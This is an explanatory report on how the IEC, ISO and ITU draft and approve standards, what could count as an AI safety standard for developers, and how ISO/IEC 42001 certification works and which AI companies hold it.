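# Will the IEC, ISO and ITU publish safety standards for AI developers? What exists, what is being drafted and what stands in the way

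## What the IEC, ISO and ITU are and how they make a standard

Most of the world's formal technical standards come from three organisations based in Geneva: the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and ISO, whose full name is the International Organization for Standardization. In their shared drafting rules, the IEC and ISO define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Standards set, for example, the size of a shipping container and the format in which a phone compresses video. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

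All three organisations now work on artificial intelligence and have promised standards for safe AI. Whether they publish those standards, and how much the standards could require of a company that trains AI models, depends a good deal on who may propose a standard, who votes on it and how small a minority can stop it.

The IEC dates from 1906 and covers electrical and electronic technology. ISO began work in 1947 and covers nearly everything else, from screw threads to food safety. Both have one member per country, commonly called a national body (officially a "member body" in ISO and a "National Committee" in the IEC). Some national bodies are private associations, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States and DIN in Germany, while others are government agencies, such as China's SAC. Companies cannot join, but their engineers take part as experts appointed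 by a national body. Each national body is supposed to weigh all the interests in its country before it votes.

The ITU dates from 1865 and, unlike the IEC and ISO, is a specialised agency of the United Nations, with 194 member states. Companies can join as "Sector Members" and do much of the technical work, but governments make the final decisions. The US vote in the ITU therefore comes from the US government, whereas its vote in ISO comes from a private association that has consulted American industry. The relevant part of the ITU is its standardisation sector, ITU-T, which studies technical, operating and tariff questions in telecommunications, according to ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2025). Every four years an assembly of the members sets the topics, and study groups then write the standards.

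### JTC 1 and SC 42

The IEC covers electronics and ISO covers everything else. Computing falls between the two, so they handle it together in a joint technical committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives, their procedural rulebook, gives each country one vote in a joint committee (ISO/IEC, 2026). A country with separate bodies for ISO and the IEC must put one in charge and send a single delegation.

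Each country chooses whether to be a participating member (P-member), which must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, or an observing member (O-member), which receives the documents and may comment. When JTC 1 met in São Paulo in May 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members, including the national bodies of China, India, Russia and the United States. It also listed ITU-T and the European Commission among the liaison organisations.

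JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, and the one for artificial intelligence is SC 42. JTC 1 resolved to create it at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and the management boards of ISO and the IEC took up the proposal in November 2017. SC 42 was meant to be the single focal point for AI, writing general standards and advising the many other committees whose products were starting to contain AI. At its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, SC 42 answered comments on the plan from ISO's board, partly by adding societal concerns to its programme, and final ratification followed in May. The committee also took over JTC 1's existing work on big data.

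SC 42's scope, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) give it, is simply "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence", together with the advisory role. ANSI runs the secretariat. Five working groups do most of the drafting:

- WG 1 writes foundational standards, among them ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation.
- WG 2 covers data.
- WG 3 covers trustworthiness, which takes in robustness and much of what bears on safety.
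- WG 4 collects use cases and writes guidance on applications.
- WG 5 deals with computational methods.

SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees. One, with IEC subcommittee 65A, works on functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping equipment from causing harm when part of it fails. Another, with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, covers how auditors and testers check whether someone has met a standard.

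SC 42 had 32 published documents, 44 projects in progress and more than 800 individual experts in September 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). The plan gives the number of P-members as 40 in one place and 45 in another, and lists 25 observers.

### Kinds of document, and the word "shall"

ISO and the IEC publish Technical Specifications and Technical Reports as well as International Standards. An International Standard has gone through every stage of approval. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or one on which the committee could not get enough support for a full standard. It may contain requirements, and two competing specifications can exist on the same subject. A Technical Report (TR) only provides information, such as a survey of the state of the art or an explanation of the thinking behind a standard. Under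 the rules, it cannot contain requirements or recommendations. All three carry an ISO/IEC number and look much alike in a catalogue, which makes it easy to overcount the standards on a subject.

The ITU-T calls its standards Recommendations. Despite the name, a Recommendation is the ITU's full equivalent of an International Standard, and it can contain provisions that are mandatory for anyone who claims to comply with it.

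A document's effect depends just as much on its verbs. In ISO and IEC drafting, "shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform to the document must meet without deviation, while "should" marks a recommendation, which the reader is free to ignore. An auditor can fail a company only for not meeting a requirement, so a company can't be certified against a document made up entirely of guidance.

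ISO and IEC also require that every requirement in a standard be objectively verifiable, which is a heavy constraint on a subject like AI safety. Drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong", and they may not specify a product's reliability if no known test could confirm it in a reasonably short time. Where possible, they should also write requirements in terms of performance rather than design. The Directives give the example of a table, for which it is better to state the load it has to bear than to require four wooden legs. The verification rule would rule out "the model shall be adequately safe" in an International Standard. A committee would need a measurable property, a test for it and a threshold.

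### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract can make it mandatory by referring to it, as the Directives state.

A law can require companies to conform to a standard, or it can treat conformity as evidence that a company has met the law, as the European Union does with its harmonised standards. A ministry or a hospital can require a certificate in its call for tenders, which excludes bidders without one. A bank that buys an AI system can write ISO/IEC 42001 into the supply agreement, so that a supplier's failure to conform is a breach of contract. Insurers can make cover, or its price, depend on conformity. After an accident, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may well consider the published standard.

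Trade law gives international standards a weight that few other rulebooks have. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate products are expected to build on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The WTO's committee applies six principles to judge whether a standard counts as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. A safety code that a handful of AI companies wrote among themselves would be unlikely to meet several of these, however good its content.

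### One proposal from start to finish

Until recently, ISO, the IEC and JTC 1 each had a supplement with its own procedures. ISO (2026) announced in May that a single rulebook would replace them, and the new Part 1 of the Directives has applied to every project, including SC 42's, since 5 October 2026.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that every developer should test a new model for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to disregard its safety training) before release. The engineer wants SC 42 to turn the test into an International Standard. Only a national body, another committee, SC 42's own secretariat, certain liaison organisations, or the central management of ISO or the IEC can propose one. The company can't, so the engineer must first persuade the national body in their country. If the idea is still rough, SC 42 can register it as a preliminary work item and study it for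 up to 24 months.

*New work item proposal.* The national body submits a form with a justification, a named project leader and at least an outline of the text. The P-members of SC 42 then vote, normally over 12 weeks, though the chair can shorten the ballot to eight. Approval requires a yes from two-thirds of the P-members voting. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without a stated reason. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the P-members that voted yes must also nominate experts to do the work, which screens out proposals that have support but too few people to develop them. If 24 countries vote yes, eight vote no with reasons and eight abstain, the proposal has 24 of 32 counted votes, or 75%, which is enough. But if only four of the 24 nominate experts, the proposal fails, and the proposer's remaining option is an extra four-week ballot to find a fifth.

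*Working draft.* The project now goes to a working group, probably WG 3. Its experts come from the P-members and some liaison organisations. Those appointed by a P-member act in a personal capacity, without instructions from their country. The group drafts until it agrees, without a ballot. The engineer can join if the national body nominates them. A company's staff probably have the most influence on the text at this stage, because they are drafting it.

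*Committee draft.* SC 42 circulates the text to all its members for comment, again without a vote, for eight weeks by default and 16 at most. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair decides that there is consensus. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may go ahead if it cannot. If the chair is in doubt, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough. The chair can skip this stage if the working group's experts already agree.

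*Draft International Standard (DIS).* The first vote on the text itself takes place at this stage and lasts 12 weeks. Every national body may now take part, whether or not it belongs to SC 42. National bodies must give technical reasons for a no vote and may not attach conditions to a yes vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes without technical comments.

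With 40 P-members, two ballots on the jailbreak standard could go like this:

| | Ballot A | Ballot B |
|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 28 | 26 |
| P-members against, with technical comments | 7 | 10 |
| P-members against, without technical comments (not counted) | 1 | 0 |
| P-members abstaining (not counted) | 4 | 4 |
| Other national bodies in favour | 10 | 9 |
| Other national bodies against, with technical comments | 2 | 3 |
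| P-member votes in favour (at least two-thirds) | 28 of 35, or 80% | 26 of 36, or 72% |
| All votes against (at most one-quarter) | 9 of 47, or 19% | 13 of 48, or 27% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Ballot B easily passes the two-thirds test but still fails, because 13 of the 48 votes are against it, which is more than a quarter. If one of the 13 had voted yes, the votes against would have been exactly a quarter and the draft would have passed. If only P-members voted, a draft would in effect need three-quarters of them, not just two-thirds. The two-thirds test matters when many countries outside the committee vote yes, since it stops them from passing a draft without enough support from P-members. For projects that SC 42 shares with another committee, only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds, according to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association.

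Because such a small minority can block a standard, drafters have a reason to compromise early. If a dozen countries dislike a mandatory jailbreak test, the working group can save the project by changing "shall" to "should", which makes the test a recommendation, and the document will still be an International Standard.

After the ballot, the working group goes through the comments. A draft that passed and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. One that passed but needs technical changes normally goes to a final vote, although the chair may circulate it again as a revised DIS. A draft that failed can go to a second ballot of eight weeks, return to the committee stage, become a Technical Specification, or be cancelled.

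*Final draft International Standard (FDIS).* All national bodies vote again, this time over six weeks, and the same two tests apply. Nobody can change the technical content at this stage, so comments are kept for the next revision. A project has 36 months to reach this stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If the final draft fails, the committee can rework it, publish it as a Technical Specification or abandon the project.

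*Publication.* ISO and the IEC correct any remaining errors and publish the standard within six weeks. National bodies may then adopt it as a national standard.

Technical Specifications and Technical Reports have a shorter approval process than full standards. A Technical Specification can skip the DIS ballot and needs one eight-week vote with two-thirds of the P-members in favour. A Technical Report needs only a simple majority.

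### How the ITU approves a Recommendation

The ITU-T approves texts by one of two routes, depending on their subject, and neither uses a weighted ballot of this kind. ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022) assigns the traditional approval process to Recommendations with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on tariffs or numbering plans, and to texts whose scope is in doubt. Everything else is presumed technical and takes the alternative approval process. A study group can move a text from one route to the other by consensus. ITU says the vast majority of ITU-T standards take the alternative route. Finished Recommendations have the same status on either route.

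The alternative process can be very quick once a text exists. Recommendation A.8 governs it. ITU (2023) set out the steps in a working text, and ITU (2024) left them unchanged in the edition now in force. A study group first "consents" to a draft, meaning that it considers the text mature. States and Sector Members then have four weeks to comment, a period known as the last call. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the Recommendation is approved without another meeting. If there are substantive comments, experts try to resolve them, and the revised text goes either to another three weeks of review or to a study group meeting. At the meeting, the study group seeks a decision that nobody opposes. If it can't reach one, the Recommendation still passes if no more than one Member State present objects. Companies can comment and cause delays throughout the process, but their objections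 don't count in this final step.

The traditional process puts governments in charge from the start. A study group first "determines" that a draft is mature, after which the text can't switch routes. The director of the ITU's standardisation bureau then announces the planned approval to all members at least three months before the meeting that will decide, and formally asks the Member States to let the study group proceed. The full text must be available in the official languages at least a month before the meeting, where the study group agrees it. ITU's list of drafts on this route in September 2026 included one defining terms for identifiers and one on the ITU-T's own working methods. These rules are unlikely to change soon, because the 2024 assembly in New Delhi received proposals to revise Resolution 1 but deferred any updates to the next assembly, in 2028 (ITU, 2024).

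For AI safety, the rule that separates the two routes may matter more than the steps within them. A single Member State can stop an approval under the alternative process by declaring, at the meeting that is about to approve the text, that it has policy or regulatory implications. The draft then either moves to the traditional process or goes back for a new last call. A Recommendation that told AI developers what they must test before releasing a model could well prompt such a declaration, which would be unlikely for one on how to label a data format.

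## What would count as a safety standard for AI developers

Whether the IEC, ISO and ITU have already published a safety standard for AI developers depends on what counts as one. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard on how an organisation manages its AI work, counts under a broad definition. It doesn't count if a safety standard must specify what a company has to show before it releases a model that could help build a biological weapon.

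Five questions are enough to sort the candidate standards. They resemble the list in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for committees that write about safety. Under the guide, anyone proposing a safety standard should establish who will apply it, what type of standard it is, and whether it will be used for testing or certification.

### Five questions

For a document to count, at least one of the IEC, ISO and ITU must publish it. All three can issue matching text under their own numbers, as they did with the video format H.264, and a joint text on AI safety would carry the most weight. Rules from a European standards body, a government institute or a group of companies do not count unless one of the three adopts them. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) describes one route to adoption, in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits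 it to ISO and the IEC for approval.

*Does it contain requirements?* The document needs at least some "shall" clauses. ISO and the IEC use the word "standard" broadly in their safety guide, where it includes Technical Reports and guides. But for management system standards, the family that includes ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC's *Annex SL* (2018) distinguishes Type A, which give requirements, from Type B, which give guidelines. A Type B document would not count here.

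A standard counts only if developers have to do something to conform to it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, does not count because its requirements apply to the firms that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). Standards that apply to any organisation that makes, sells or uses AI can count, even though they also cover organisations such as a bank that has bought a chatbot.

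A safety standard aims to prevent harm, but many AI standards have another purpose. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of Recommendation Y.3172, which defines data formats and control points for adding machine learning to 5G networks. In their guide, ISO and the IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk beyond what a society accepts in a given context, so a safe product can still carry some risk. These definitions are narrower than common usage in AI. Many people would call a model that discriminates against some job applicants a safety problem, although it injures nobody in this sense.

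The presence or absence of the word "safety" in a title doesn't reliably show whether a standard is about safety. ISO/IEC advise committees to avoid the word where it adds no information, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A catalogue search for "AI safety" will therefore miss standards that are almost entirely about it.

*Can an outsider, such as a customer, regulator or certification firm, check compliance?* *FprEN ISO 17007* (2025), ISO/IEC's guidance on drafting documents for use in such checks, covers requirements, methods such as tests, and rules for carrying out the assessment. The outsider also needs access, because a requirement about a model's behaviour is of little use to an auditor who cannot run the model.

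### Three readings

"Safety standard for AI developers" can mean three things, depending on the answers to these questions. A draft does not count under any of the three meanings until it is published.

On the broad reading, any published requirements for how AI developers manage risk count as a safety standard, even if they apply to every kind of AI and name no hazards. ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious candidate.

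Under the middle reading, a standard must contain requirements or test methods made for generative models, which produce text, images or code, or for general-purpose models, which have many uses. Committees wrote many of the older AI standards with single-task systems in mind. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 AI standards experts and took fairness in language models as their case, point to ISO/IEC TS 12791, which covers ways to measure and treat unwanted bias but is not specifically about language models. A tester can check a system that only ranks job applicants for bias by counting who gets an interview, but a language model can write about anything, so the tester first has to decide what to count.

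Under the strict reading, a safety standard must set requirements for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Those requirements must address severe risks such as cyberattack, biological misuse or loss of control, meaning an AI system that people can no longer direct or stop. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung propose something close to this in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They want safety researchers to turn best practices at the frontier into technical standards that lawmakers could then make mandatory. A reader replied that standards have difficulty influencing the leading companies and mostly spread those companies' good practices to others. If so, a standard that met the strict reading would be unusual for the standards bodies.

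Frontier developers have written their own safety frameworks. *Safety frameworks and standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these with international standards on risk management. The frameworks and standards overlap in places and diverge in others. But the frameworks don't count as safety standards under any of the three readings, because they are company documents.

A standard that met the strict reading would normally also meet the other two. A committee could write it to regulate either how the company works or what its model does, and these would be quite different documents.

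### One hazard, written three ways

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for them, how often it reviews them, how it assesses risks and what it records. This report uses "technical standard" to mean one that sets a test method, a measure, a design requirement or a performance limit for a model, system or product.

Take a model that can help an attacker break into computer networks. The clauses and figures that follow are hypothetical. A committee could write a management clause:

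> The organisation shall identify how each of its models could help a person gain unauthorised access to a computer network, decide on measures to reduce the risk, name a person responsible for them, and review the decision before every release.

An auditor would read the risk assessment, interview the person responsible and compare the review dates with the release dates. This would establish whether the company looked for the hazard, made a decision and acted on it. The auditor would learn little about how well the model could attack computer networks, and might never run the model.

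The committee could instead write a test method:

> The tester shall give the model 20 attempts at each of the 50 test networks in Annex A, with only the tools and time that the annex allows. An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the marked file. The tester shall report the number of successes in the 1,000 attempts.

Now the auditor can watch the test or repeat it, and establish whether the reported number is right. Customers and regulators can compare it with the number for a competitor's model. But no model can fail, because the clause has no threshold. A performance limit adds one:

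> The model, in the form the developer releases, shall succeed in no more than 10 of the 1,000 attempts when tested by this method.

ISO and IEC recommend that a safety requirement give a measurable characteristic and a value for it, such as the number of metres within which a machine travelling at 20 km/h has to stop. With a requirement in this form, an auditor can fail the model itself.

Suppose company A's model succeeds in 120 of the 1,000 attempts, and the company has assessed this risk, accepted it and written down its reasons. Company B's model succeeds in only four, but the company has no written risk assessment. Both companies ran the test properly and reported the result.

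| | Management clause | Test method | Performance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is tolerable | The company | Whoever uses the result | The drafting committee |
| Company A (120 successes, risk accepted in writing) | Conforms | Conforms | Fails |
| Company B (4 successes, no written assessment) | Fails | Conforms | Conforms |

Only the company with the more dangerous model satisfies the management clause. This follows from who assesses the risk, which ISO/IEC call the critical issue for drafters, and not from a defect in the drafting. A committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and write the result into the standard, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer.

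Even the performance limit leaves much uncertain, because the 50 test networks may be easier or harder than real ones, and a determined attacker may have better tools than the tester. Checking a low limit also takes many attempts. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average, and the attempts are independent, a test of 100 attempts will record no successes about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 attempts, the figure falls to about 5%.

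A technical standard could also prescribe a design, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. ISO and the IEC rank designing the hazard out as the best safety measure, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. For this hazard, the order would presumably be a model that can't write attack code, then a filter, then a usage policy.

### The case for each kind

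Process rules go out of date slowly. The management clause above would make as much sense for a model released in five years as for one released today, but the test networks in Annex A might be trivial for newer models long before the committee could revise them. Process rules also fit a company of any size. ISO/IEC's *Harmonized approach for management system standards* (2021) gives new standards of this kind the same clause numbers, titles and core text, so a company already certified for quality or information security will find much of the structure familiar.

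A certificate for an organisation may also stay valid longer than one for a model. Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed noted that language models change constantly, so a model's certificate could lose its value soon after the auditor issued it. Process rules can also help catch hazards that no committee foresaw. O'Keefe and colleagues want standards to require organisations to search for safety problems in good faith, and to forbid them from inferring that a system is safe because it has passed a checklist.

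However, a certificate of this kind gives no direct evidence about the product. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, explains this for the best-known management system standard, which deals with quality. ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's system, not its products, and certification does not imply that a product is superior or itself certified. According to a notice from DTI, the Philippine trade department, ISO does not allow companies to put ISO 9001 marks on products or packaging. Likewise, certification of an AI developer's management system does not mean that its model has passed any assessment.

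Technical rules do constrain the product, and ISO/IEC's drafting rules favour them. Committees should usually leave out requirements on how a manufacturer makes a product and specify tests of the final product instead. A common test would also fix a problem among frontier developers, which sort their risks into tiers in different ways. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* points out that this makes it hard to compare developers or to see the overall risk.

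But ISO/IEC also warn that performance requirements can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing. A limit can also have side effects. Security teams use the same skills as attackers to find holes in their own networks, so a model that can't help attackers may not be able to help security teams either. The safety guide cautions drafters against reducing one risk in a way that creates another intolerable one.

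Roberts and Ziosi favour process rules, at least for the formal bodies. They argue that ISO, the IEC and the ITU should standardise well-established "trailing-edge" matters and leave "leading-edge" tests to faster groups, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons. Part of their argument rests on fairness, where countries disagree about what a good result is. Their argument about speed applies fully to the network example, but the fairness argument applies poorly, because people with very different values can agree on whether a model retrieved a file.

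The proposed division of labour could work for this hazard, with ISO and the IEC publishing the management clause and a faster group maintaining the test networks. It would give an auditor much more evidence, but only if the clause said the company "shall" run the outside test.

### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025 the IEC, ISO and ITU jointly issued the Seoul Statement, the main outcome of that year's International AI Standards Summit, a two-day meeting hosted by the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards. According to ITU, the first summit took place in New Delhi in October 2024, alongside the ITU's standardisation assembly. That month, ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) said the Seoul meeting would aim for standards that promote "safety, transparency, and inclusivity in AI". ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards*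 (2025) put attendance in Seoul at over 300 people from 65 countries, while ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives about 270 from 49.

In the statement, the three organisations commit themselves to four things:

1. They will build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, because the effects of AI depend on where people use it and how it interacts with them, their organisations and the environment.
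2. They will deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights bear on each other. The explanation adds that drafters should consider human rights throughout the AI life cycle.
3. They will strengthen an inclusive community of many kinds of participants to develop and apply standards for the design, deployment and governance of AI.
4. They will do more with the public and private sectors to build skills and capacity in AI, so as to narrow the gaps between societies.

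The statement fully meets the test of who publishes it, because all three organisations issued it together, but it fails the other four. It contains no requirements in the standards sense, because verbs like "deepen" and "strengthen" give no verifiable criterion. It addresses the three organisations themselves, so a developer can't comply with it or breach it. The word "safe" appears once, in a list of qualities that the digital future should have, and none of the four commitments names a hazard. An outsider couldn't check progress either, because the statement contains no list of standards to write and no dates.

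ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* accurately describes the outcome as a pledge to cooperate. Safety is only one of the pledge's aims. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) highlights that the statement also treats standards as a tool for development and inclusion.

The organisations' next steps at the time were more concrete. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reported that they would draft standards on storing sensitive data and planned to look at deepfakes, misinformation and election interference. A standard on deepfakes could meet the middle reading if it specified what the makers of image and video models should do, but none of these subjects comes close to the strict reading.

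The pledge also does not bind the national bodies and governments whose approval any of these standards would need.

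## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management systems

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is their closest equivalent to a general rulebook for companies that build AI, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all advertise certificates for it. The standard covers organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, according to the scope text reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Information technology*.

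The standard requires an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly, rather than a piece of software. This summarises ISO's definition, as quoted by Hyperproof, a company that sells compliance tools.

### What a developer has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, under the same headings as ISO's other management system standards. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a summary by the consultancy The Art of Service, lists what each clause adds for AI.

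A developer first decides what its management system will cover (clause 4, context). It identifies its role, for example whether it trains models or runs someone else's, and who has a stake in its AI work. It then chooses which products, teams and sites to include. The scope can be the whole company or a single product, and the audit covers only what is in scope. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibility for carrying it out (clause 5, leadership).

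Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements relevant to safety. The developer must set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then identify its risks and rate them against those criteria. It must also assess how each AI system could affect individuals, groups and society through intended use or foreseeable misuse, and consider that assessment when rating the risks.

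Next, the developer chooses controls, which are measures such as a test before release or a log of what the system does. It must compare its choice with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked one it needs. It records in a "statement of applicability" why it included or excluded each control. An authorized manager then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

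The other clauses put the plan into effect. Clause 7 (support) covers resources, staff competence and record-keeping. Clause 8 (operation) requires the developer to carry out the plan and to repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it makes significant changes. Clause 9 (performance evaluation) requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and report to top management. Clause 10 (improvement) requires it to correct anything that goes wrong, look for the cause and check that the correction worked.

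Annex A sorts its controls into nine groups:

| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the computing resources a system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify and validate a system |
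| A.7 Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Keep use within the intended purpose |
| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the company's approach |

A company that claims to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. It can leave out a control listed in Annex A if it justifies the omission, as Mohandas explains in an introduction to the annex. For instance, a developer that bought nothing from outside could omit the control on suppliers, but an auditor would find it hard to believe that a company renting its computing power has no suppliers.

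Even the controls that a developer adopts leave it to decide much of the substance. The control on verification and validation requires the developer to define and document its measures and to specify criteria for using them, but names no test or pass mark. According to Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, a company may adopt, modify or ignore Annex B's advice on putting the controls into practice. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk. For more detail on handling risk, Splunk refers readers to a separate guidance document, ISO/IEC 23894.

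### The documents around it

ISO and the IEC have published two companions to the standard and are drafting two more.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on the impact assessment that clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires. It covers when to carry out an assessment, whom to involve, and how to record a system's uses, its foreseeable misuses and the people it may affect. Developers don't have to follow it. A general guide to implementing ISO/IEC 42001, numbered 42003, was still at an early drafting stage in June 2026, according to ISO's catalogue of SC 42's work.

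ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates (ISO, 2017). Independent certification bodies do that, and in most countries an accreditation body checks them. All certifiers of management systems work to a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that audit AI management systems, so that they are competent to assess companies that develop or deploy AI. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria.

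ISO/IEC 42006 was published on 6 July 2025, some months after Google, Anthropic and Microsoft announced their first certificates. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates credible certification only from the second half of 2025. That is a little harsh, since accredited certifiers already had to meet the general rules, but those rules don't specify what an auditor should know about AI. Most three-year certificates issued before July 2025 will come up for renewal in 2027 and 2028.

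ISO/IEC 42007, still a draft, could matter more for safety in the long run. It gives a framework and guidance for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. A scheme sets the rules for one kind of check: what to examine, which requirements to apply, how to sample and what to put on the certificate. The title refers to AI systems, so a scheme could lead to a certificate for a product, whereas certification to ISO/IEC 42001 covers only an organisation. However, the draft covers only how to design schemes, so someone else would have to supply the tests and limits.

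SC 42 is developing it with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. It has reached the Draft International Standard stage. *International Standards on AI*, a page from OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for measurement law, gave 3 November 2026 as the last day for comments through national bodies. The drafters must next resolve those comments.

### What happens in a certification audit

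The developer chooses and pays the certifier, and agrees the scope with it. Before the certifier arrives, the developer must have run its management system long enough to produce evidence for the certifier to examine, including at least one internal audit and one management review.

The initial audit has two stages, which the online guide *What is ISO Certification?* describes for management systems in general. In stage 1 the auditors review the documents, which for ISO/IEC 42001 include the scope, the AI policy, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability. The auditors check whether the system is complete on paper and whether the company is ready for stage 2.

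In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff and follow a sample of cases through the records. An auditor might pick one model release, ask for its dated impact assessment and test report, and ask which manager accepted the remaining risk and when. If the risk assessment is dated a week after the release, the auditor has found a nonconformity. The auditor might also ask an engineer how to report a concern, and then check how the company handled the last one.

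An auditor who checks only a sample can miss failures. Suppose a company made 12 releases in a year and skipped the assessment for one of them. An auditor who examines three releases at random has a 25% chance of picking that one. If the company skipped two assessments, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 45%. Frontier developers are easier to audit in this respect than most companies, because they release few major models and an auditor could examine all of them.

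The certifier grades each nonconformity the auditors find as major or minor. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones. People at the certifier who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*. These audits are shorter and cover only part of the system, while a fuller audit precedes renewal. The certifier can also call a special audit between the scheduled ones, for example after a serious complaint.

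The length of task that AI agents can complete without human help doubles roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. At that rate, it grows about eightfold in the year between surveillance visits.

### Which frontier developers hold a certificate

Google Cloud announced its certificate on 18 December 2024. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024) described the scope only as Google Cloud's "AI management system" and did not name the certifier or mention Google DeepMind, the part of the company that trains the Gemini models.

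Anthropic (2025) followed with an announcement of its own certification on 13 January. The certifier was Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). Anthropic's announcement, too, gives the scope as "our AI management system", and it refers readers to the company's online Trust Center for the certificate. An outside register, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has an entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

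Microsoft's certificates name particular products. Microsoft (2025) reported in March that it had received one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat from the certifier Mastermind. Mastermind also issued Microsoft's certificate covering Azure AI Foundry Models, which gives customers access to AI models, and Microsoft Security Copilot. Microsoft says it makes the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot available along with the certificate. The report is more useful to an outsider because it can show what the auditors examined.

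It is unclear whether OpenAI is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists ISO standards on information security and privacy for its business products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO certifications, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among them. The July list omits two of those four, so it isn't exhaustive. However, the third-party tracker StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026) recorded ISO/IEC 42001 as listed on the portal on 10 June. A customer who needs to know can ask OpenAI for the certificate.

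The scope statement of any of these certificates matters more than the announcement. A certificate for a cloud service or an office assistant may cover how the company offers a model to customers but not the decisions made in training it. A buyer worried about dangerous capabilities would want the scope to include model training and release decisions.

Certificates are spreading well beyond AI laboratories. *AI Governance Handbook* lists IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore among the holders. It credits Anthropic with the first certificate, though Google Cloud announced its own almost four weeks earlier.

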